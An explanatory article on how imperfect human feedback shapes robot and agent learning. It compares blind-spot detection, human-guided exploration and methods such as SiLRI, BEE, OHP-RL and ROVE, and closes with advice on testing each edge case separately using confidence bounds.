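3. *Calibrate.* Oversampling makes blind spots look more common than they are. The method sets aside 30% of the data before training and chooses a threshold that flags the right share of it.
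4. *Ask selectively.* The agent follows its usual policy, but asks for an action whenever the map puts its current state above the threshold.

Robohub's *Identifying artificial intelligence blind spots* explains that aggregation can flag a situation even if the agent acted acceptably in it 90% of the time. A majority vote would mark that situation as safe. The classifier can also flag states that nobody has labelled, but only if blind spots coincide with something the agent can observe. For example, a car that can't recognise ambulances may still detect that a vehicle is unusually large.

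### Why demonstrations missed errors that corrections caught

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two games. In Catcher, the agent learns to move a paddle to catch falling fruit. In the changed version, some fruit is bad and the paddle should move away from it, but the agent can't see which fruit is bad. In FlappyBird, a bird flies between pipes and should stay low near copper ones, but the agent can't see what the pipes are made of.

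A strict reviewer accepted only the best action, while a lenient one objected only to serious mistakes. The Catcher columns show F1 scores for states that had received feedback. F1 combines the share of flagged states that are blind spots with the share of blind spots that were flagged, and a perfect score is 1. The FlappyBird columns show the results when the agent used the finished map to decide when to ask for help.

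| Feedback | Catcher, strict | Catcher, lenient | FlappyBird reward, lenient | FlappyBird steps with a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | 0.996 | 0.825 | – | – |
| Random actions | 0.997 | 0.837 | – | – |
| Demonstrations | 0.487 | 0.209 | −186 | 23% |
| Reviewed demonstrations | 0.476 | 0.084 | −373 | 5% |
| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.636 | −125 | 14% |
| Never asking | – | – | −316 | 0% |
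| Always asking | – | – | 13 | 100% |

With a lenient reviewer, corrections worked much better than demonstrations. A good player avoids bad fruit, so the demonstrations include few states where the agent's mistake is serious. The agent moves under every fruit, so it reaches those states, and corrections show what is wrong there.

Reviewing the demonstrations made the labels more accurate but made the agent perform worse. When the agent was far from a bad fruit, its action differed from the reviewer's but was still acceptable, so the review marked those states as safe. The agent then kept moving towards the fruit and reached states that no label covered. In FlappyBird, the agent trained with reviewed labels did worse than one that never asked for help. Without the review, the agent treated every difference in action as a possible blind spot and asked for help while it was still out of danger.

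In Catcher, corrections lost their advantage when the reviewer was strict. The reviewer steered the agent back as soon as it left the best route, so corrections covered much the same states as demonstrations. Someone who wants to find blind spots in a simulator should therefore let the agent stray some way from the best route before stepping in.

### When the reviewer has the same blind spot

The reviewer in these experiments was a program that had learned to play the changed version of each game. It had access to the type of fruit and the material of the pipes. Its value estimates defined which actions were acceptable, so its judgments were correct by definition. This let Ramakrishnan and colleagues study the other sources of noise separately.

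Repeated review corrects only some of a human reviewer's mistakes. If a reviewer overlooks a bad action 30% of the time at random, they will miss it in all four of four independent reviews only 0.8% of the time. But if they never notice that kind of action, a hundred reviews will produce a hundred "acceptable" labels, and combining those labels will only increase confidence that the state is safe. Having the agent ask the reviewer for help fails too, because the reviewer would recommend the same bad action.

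A follow-up paper, *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019), drops the assumption of a perfect reviewer. It studies how to learn the blind spots of both the person and the agent, and uses them to decide which should be in control. This makes sense when their blind spots differ. A driver who recognises ambulances but misses cyclists at night could share control with a car that recognises the cyclists but misses the ambulances. If the car had learned from that driver to overlook cyclists, switching control would not help.

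### What each remedy costs

A trainer can reduce human influence during training without extra people by cutting it in steps and testing the agent without help after each one. Halving the demo ratio four times, from 50% to about 3%, with 60 test runs after each cut, takes 240 test runs. If success falls and doesn't recover with more practice, the last cut came too early. Reducing human influence allows the agent to change its method, but the agent may still have no reason to try another.

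Episodes without guidance can supply that reason if they make the agent use an alternative. A robot that always grasps from the left will probably keep doing so in its unguided episodes. Blocking that side would force it to practise the other grasp. If that grasp takes 500 runs of 30 seconds each to become useful, the practice uses about four hours of robot time. During those hours, it is fairer to judge the new grasp by whether its success rate is rising than by whether it already matches the old one.

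Demonstrators with different habits can fill gaps in each other's demonstrations before training starts. If two people each independently overlook 20% of the possible errors, both overlook only 4%. If they learned from the same instructor, the overlap could be close to the full 20%. But the extra variety can make copying harder. A policy that averages a grasp from the left with one from the right may reach for the middle, where neither person would grasp.

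Reviewing disagreements between the person and the agent can reveal mistakes by either, but most differences are harmless. A reviewer can start with the disagreements where the critic estimates the largest gap in value between the two actions, then settle them by running both actions from the same state. Distinguishing an action that succeeds 70% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time takes about 60 runs of each, so a physical robot can test only a few disagreements. Comparing the agent with its teacher misses inherited errors, because the two agree on them, so the comparison should also include someone who did not train the agent.

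Finding failures that no one has encountered requires changing the conditions on purpose. Zhao and colleagues, whose operators let their robots fail, also moved objects while the robots were working. A robot that had learned by copying corrections closed a bin lid in 93% of ordinary attempts, but in only 7% when someone moved the bin as the gripper approached. Each figure comes from 15 attempts, and a drop that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

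The difficulty is the number of possible changes. Six conditions with five settings each give 15,625 combinations. A well-chosen set of 25 runs can include every pair of settings from different conditions at least once, which would expose many failures that depend on one or two conditions. But it could easily miss a failure that requires three conditions together, such as dim light, a worn gripper and a tight socket.

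### Steering exploration without copying people

People can also influence where the agent goes without showing it how to act. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, introduce a method called HuGE (Human Guided Exploration) that separates the two. The person sees pictures of two states the agent has reached and clicks on the one closer to the goal. The method works like this:

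1. A network learns from these clicks to estimate each state's distance f from the goal.
2. The agent picks a state it has reached before, with probability proportional to exp(−αf), and tries to return to it.
3. From there, it takes random actions to find new states.
4. It relabels the run as a successful way of reaching the states it actually reached, and trains its policy to repeat its own actions.

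The clicks affect only the first two steps. If people rank the states badly, the agent spends time in the wrong places, but it still learns how to reach the states it finds there. Similarly, POPE starts language models from the opening of a human solution but doesn't train them to reproduce it.

The constant α sets how strongly the agent favors states that people rank as promising. Suppose three states have estimated distances of 1, 2 and 3. With α at 1, the agent explores from them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. If people have wrongly ranked the most promising state last, the agent still explores from it in 9% of attempts. With α at 5, it does so in about one attempt in 22,000.

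#### Tests with noisy labels

Torne and colleagues tested the effect of mistakes in a simulated four-room maze, with a program standing in for the person. They added random noise to the distances the program compared. The start and the goal are about 1.6 units apart, and neighbouring rooms are about 0.5 apart. If each distance gets its own noise with a standard deviation of 1, the program would misjudge two states one room apart about 36% of the time.

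At that noise level, the learned distances pointed to three places, only one of which was the goal. The agent learned to reach all three. More noise made learning slower, but the agent still found the goal. An agent that uses such comparisons as its reward can get stuck at one of the wrong places. Even with no added noise, such an agent finished 0.48 units from the goal on average, compared with 0.02 for HuGE.

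In a simulated kitchen, a robot had to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet in order. To guide it, 109 volunteers made 2,678 comparisons, and most volunteers spent only a couple of minutes. The agent learned faster from them than from the program's labels, and faster than from four people who made 1,670 comparisons. This suggests that variety among the volunteers did no harm, although the larger group also provided more labels.

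The noise in the maze was random, so it tended to cancel out, but an error shared by every volunteer would not. If they all judged a dead end to be closer to the goal because of its straight-line distance, more clicks would send the agent there more often. With HuGE's soft choice of states, the agent would still try other routes sometimes, but finding the goal could take much longer.

People also choose the goal, so their blind spots can affect what counts as success. If the goal is a picture of a peg in its socket, a run counts as a success even if it scratches the far side. On physical robots, Torne and colleagues began with five demonstrations to save time, and these could also pass on human habits. The team then needed only about 150 comparisons in six hours of training to teach a robot to draw a letter.

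### Trusting some corrections more than others

Many robot tasks take too long to learn without any copying. The critic filter in Nair and colleagues' method drops demonstrated actions that the critic rates below the agent's own. Four newer methods make finer distinctions, but each would tend to keep a certain kind of human error.

| Method | A correction counts for more when | An error it could keep |
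|---|---|---|
| SiLRI | People act consistently in that state | A habit that everyone shares |
| BEE | People are consistent in that part of the movement | A shared habit in one joint |
| OHP-RL | The critic rates it above the agent's action | A bad correction that the critic overrates |
| ROVE | It leads to a better outcome than usual | Damage that the reward doesn't measure |

#### SiLRI: a limit for each state

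*SiLRI*, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in December 2025, fits a model of the person's actions in each state. The model gives the average action, β(s), and the typical spread around it, σ(s). The robot's action should then satisfy

‖π(s) − β(s)‖² ≤ 6σ(s) + 0.1.

Actions run from −1 to 1 in each dimension. The robot's action may be up to 0.47 from the person's average when the spread is 0.02, and up to 1.14 when it is 0.2. When Zhao and colleagues measured 20 demonstrations of hanging a decorative knot, people picked up the knot in much the same way but varied more near the hook, where the task needs more precision. The robot therefore has more freedom to find its own method at the hook.

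A learned multiplier λ(s) enforces the limit. The policy gives weight λ/(1 + λ) to staying near the person's average action and 1/(1 + λ) to the critic's value estimates. λ grows when the robot breaks the limit and shrinks otherwise. In two tasks, the average λ rose above 1 early in training and then settled around 0.3, so the weight on copying the person fell from more than half to about 23% without a schedule set in advance.

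SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. On the knot task, it held 100% success after an hour, while HG-DAgger, which only imitates human actions, fell to 40% as clumsy corrections accumulated. When someone moved the knot just before the robot picked it up, SiLRI's success fell to 53%, mostly because the gripper failed to close. SiLRI controls the gripper by imitation alone, so these gripper failures came from the part of the policy that had not learned from reward.

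An operator can be consistent and still be wrong. If an operator always grasps within 2 mm of a point 30 mm to the left, SiLRI allows little departure from that grasp. Adding a second operator who grasps 30 mm to the right would raise the combined spread from about 2 mm to 30 mm and relax the limit. The average would lie in the middle, where neither operator grasps, so the critic would still have to guide the robot to one side. Zhao and colleagues compared a skilled operator with an unskilled one, but each trained a separate robot policy, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of combining operators.

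#### BEE: a limit for each part of the movement

*BEE*, from September 2026, comes from a separate team, also cited as Zhao and colleagues. They measured corrections to the seven joints of a robot arm plugging in a phone charger and found that the spread was about three times as large for the most variable joint as for the most consistent one. A single limit on the whole action constrained one of the least consistent joints most strongly. BEE shifted the strongest constraint to the most consistent joint.

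The distinction mattered most where the starting policy was weak. BEE raised a pretrained robot model's success at hanging a snack packet on a rack from 0% to 85%. A version with one limit per state did far worse on that task but matched BEE on phone charging, where the starting policy already succeeded 90% of the time. DAgger, which copies all the corrections equally, lowered success on phone charging to 63%.

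SiLRI scored zero on two of BEE's tasks, but it had to learn them from scratch in a few dozen episodes, while BEE refined a pretrained model. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the limits themselves. BEE's estimates of human consistency are least reliable where corrections are sparse, as they are likely to be in rare edge cases. BEE lists training with several operators as future work.

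#### OHP-RL: a preference instead of a target

*OHP-RL*, by Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, treats a takeover as a choice between two actions. The policy moves towards the person's action and away from the one the person rejected. A gate sets the strength of this push in each state, with the target

gate = σ(Q(s, person's action) − Q(s, agent's current action)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the critic's estimate is 0.9 for the person's action and 0.4 for the agent's, the target is 0.62, and if the estimates are swapped, it is 0.38. The correction loses influence as the agent improves but never disappears. In states where nobody stepped in, training pushes the gate towards zero.

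| Task | SiLRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 100% | 100% |
| Push a ball | 46% | 70% |
| Move a sandbag | 66% | 68% |
| Move a sandbag, with corrections that only lead to safety | 30% | 52% |

The last row is the most useful for understanding imperfect help. In the main sandbag test, the operator moved the robot close to a good path. In the variant, every correction moved it away from danger without advancing the task. SiLRI's success rate fell by more than half, while OHP-RL's fell by about a quarter. An operator who recognises danger but doesn't know the best solution may therefore do less harm with OHP-RL.

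The gate needs a reward to work from. When Mo and colleagues trained the bell policy on preferences alone, it succeeded in only 34% of attempts. A fixed gate of 0.5 reached 76%, even though the learned gate also averaged close to 0.5. The learned gate did worse because it was highest near the bell, where a sideways approach could knock the bell over.

#### ROVE: leaving out the fumbling

*ROVE* (June 2026) has to separate an operator's awkward first movements from the recovery that follows. Setting the boundary late may discard some useful actions, but setting it early counts hesitation as part of the recovery. The critic can then overrate that hesitation because it gives extra weight to good outcomes.

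On the whiteboard task, placing the boundary after the awkward stage gave 65% success, compared with 50% at the moment of takeover. Each placement had only 20 attempts, so the difference is three successes (13 against 10) and could easily be chance. The argument for a late boundary is more convincing than these results. The full method reached 80% with a shorter planning horizon for the critic.

ROVE also trains its critic on videos of people doing the task. The videos supplied examples of unfinished work and recovery that were rare in the robot's own data. On one held-out run, a critic trained without the videos overrated a half-erased board, and adding them corrected this. The critic rates states, not actions, so the videos don't need to match the robot's controls. This makes it easier to include people with different habits, though ROVE's experiments did not test that.

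### Testing each edge case by itself

An overall success rate can hide a blind spot. Suppose 0.5% of sockets are blocked halfway down, and a robot inserts pegs correctly into every ordinary socket but fails on every blocked one. Its overall success rate is 99.5%, and a test of 200 random runs has a 37% chance of including no blocked sockets.

The test therefore needs a separate score for each type of edge case, with situations that someone stages on purpose. For the peg robot, it might look like this:

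| Type of edge case | How to stage it | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Rare: a cracked socket | Crack sockets deliberately | Sockets that survive |
| Hard to reach: a dropped peg | Start with the peg on the table | Recoveries without help |
| Looks ordinary: a blocked socket | Mix blocked and open sockets | Blocked sockets where the robot stops or asks before forcing the peg, and needless stops at open ones |
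| Outside the demonstrations: the left side is out of reach | Put an obstacle on the left | Successful grasps from another side |
| Unnoticed damage: a scratch on the far side | Run ordinary insertions | Scratches found by an inspector who didn't train the robot |

The number of trials needed depends on how rare failures must be. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 trials without a failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So if 300 trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. One failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. Waiting for 300 blocked sockets to occur would take about 60,000 ordinary runs.

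By the same calculation, a robot with a perfect score on a small test may still have a substantial failure rate. SiLRI's 15 successes in 15 attempts at the undisturbed knot task are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%, and BEE's 60 successes in 60 attempts at phone charging are compatible with a rate of up to 5%. These tests are large enough to compare training methods, but they don't show that a robot is ready to work unsupervised.

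The 95% confidence level applies to each type separately. With five types, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be about 23%. Keeping that chance near 5% takes about 460 clean trials of each type instead of 300. The trials also have to vary in ways that matter, such as the socket, the lighting and the starting position, because 300 attempts at one blocked socket mostly measure performance on that socket.

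Much of this effort can wait until the obvious failures are gone:

1. Run ten trials of each type. Ten clean trials already make a failure rate above 26% unlikely, and a total failure will show up on the first attempt.
2. For each type that fails, find out whether the agent lacks information, practice or a reward that registers the problem, and fix that first.
3. Set a limit for each type according to the harm a failure would do, and run enough new trials to check it. Use a simulator or dummy parts where failures are dangerous, with a smaller test on the real equipment.
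4. Repeat the trials for every type after retraining, since fixing one failure can bring back another.

The people who write the list of edge cases have blind spots too, so someone outside the training team should add to it. The list should also include any new kinds of failure seen in actual use. The training data should not include sockets from the final test. Otherwise, passing the test may show only that the robot has learned those particular sockets.
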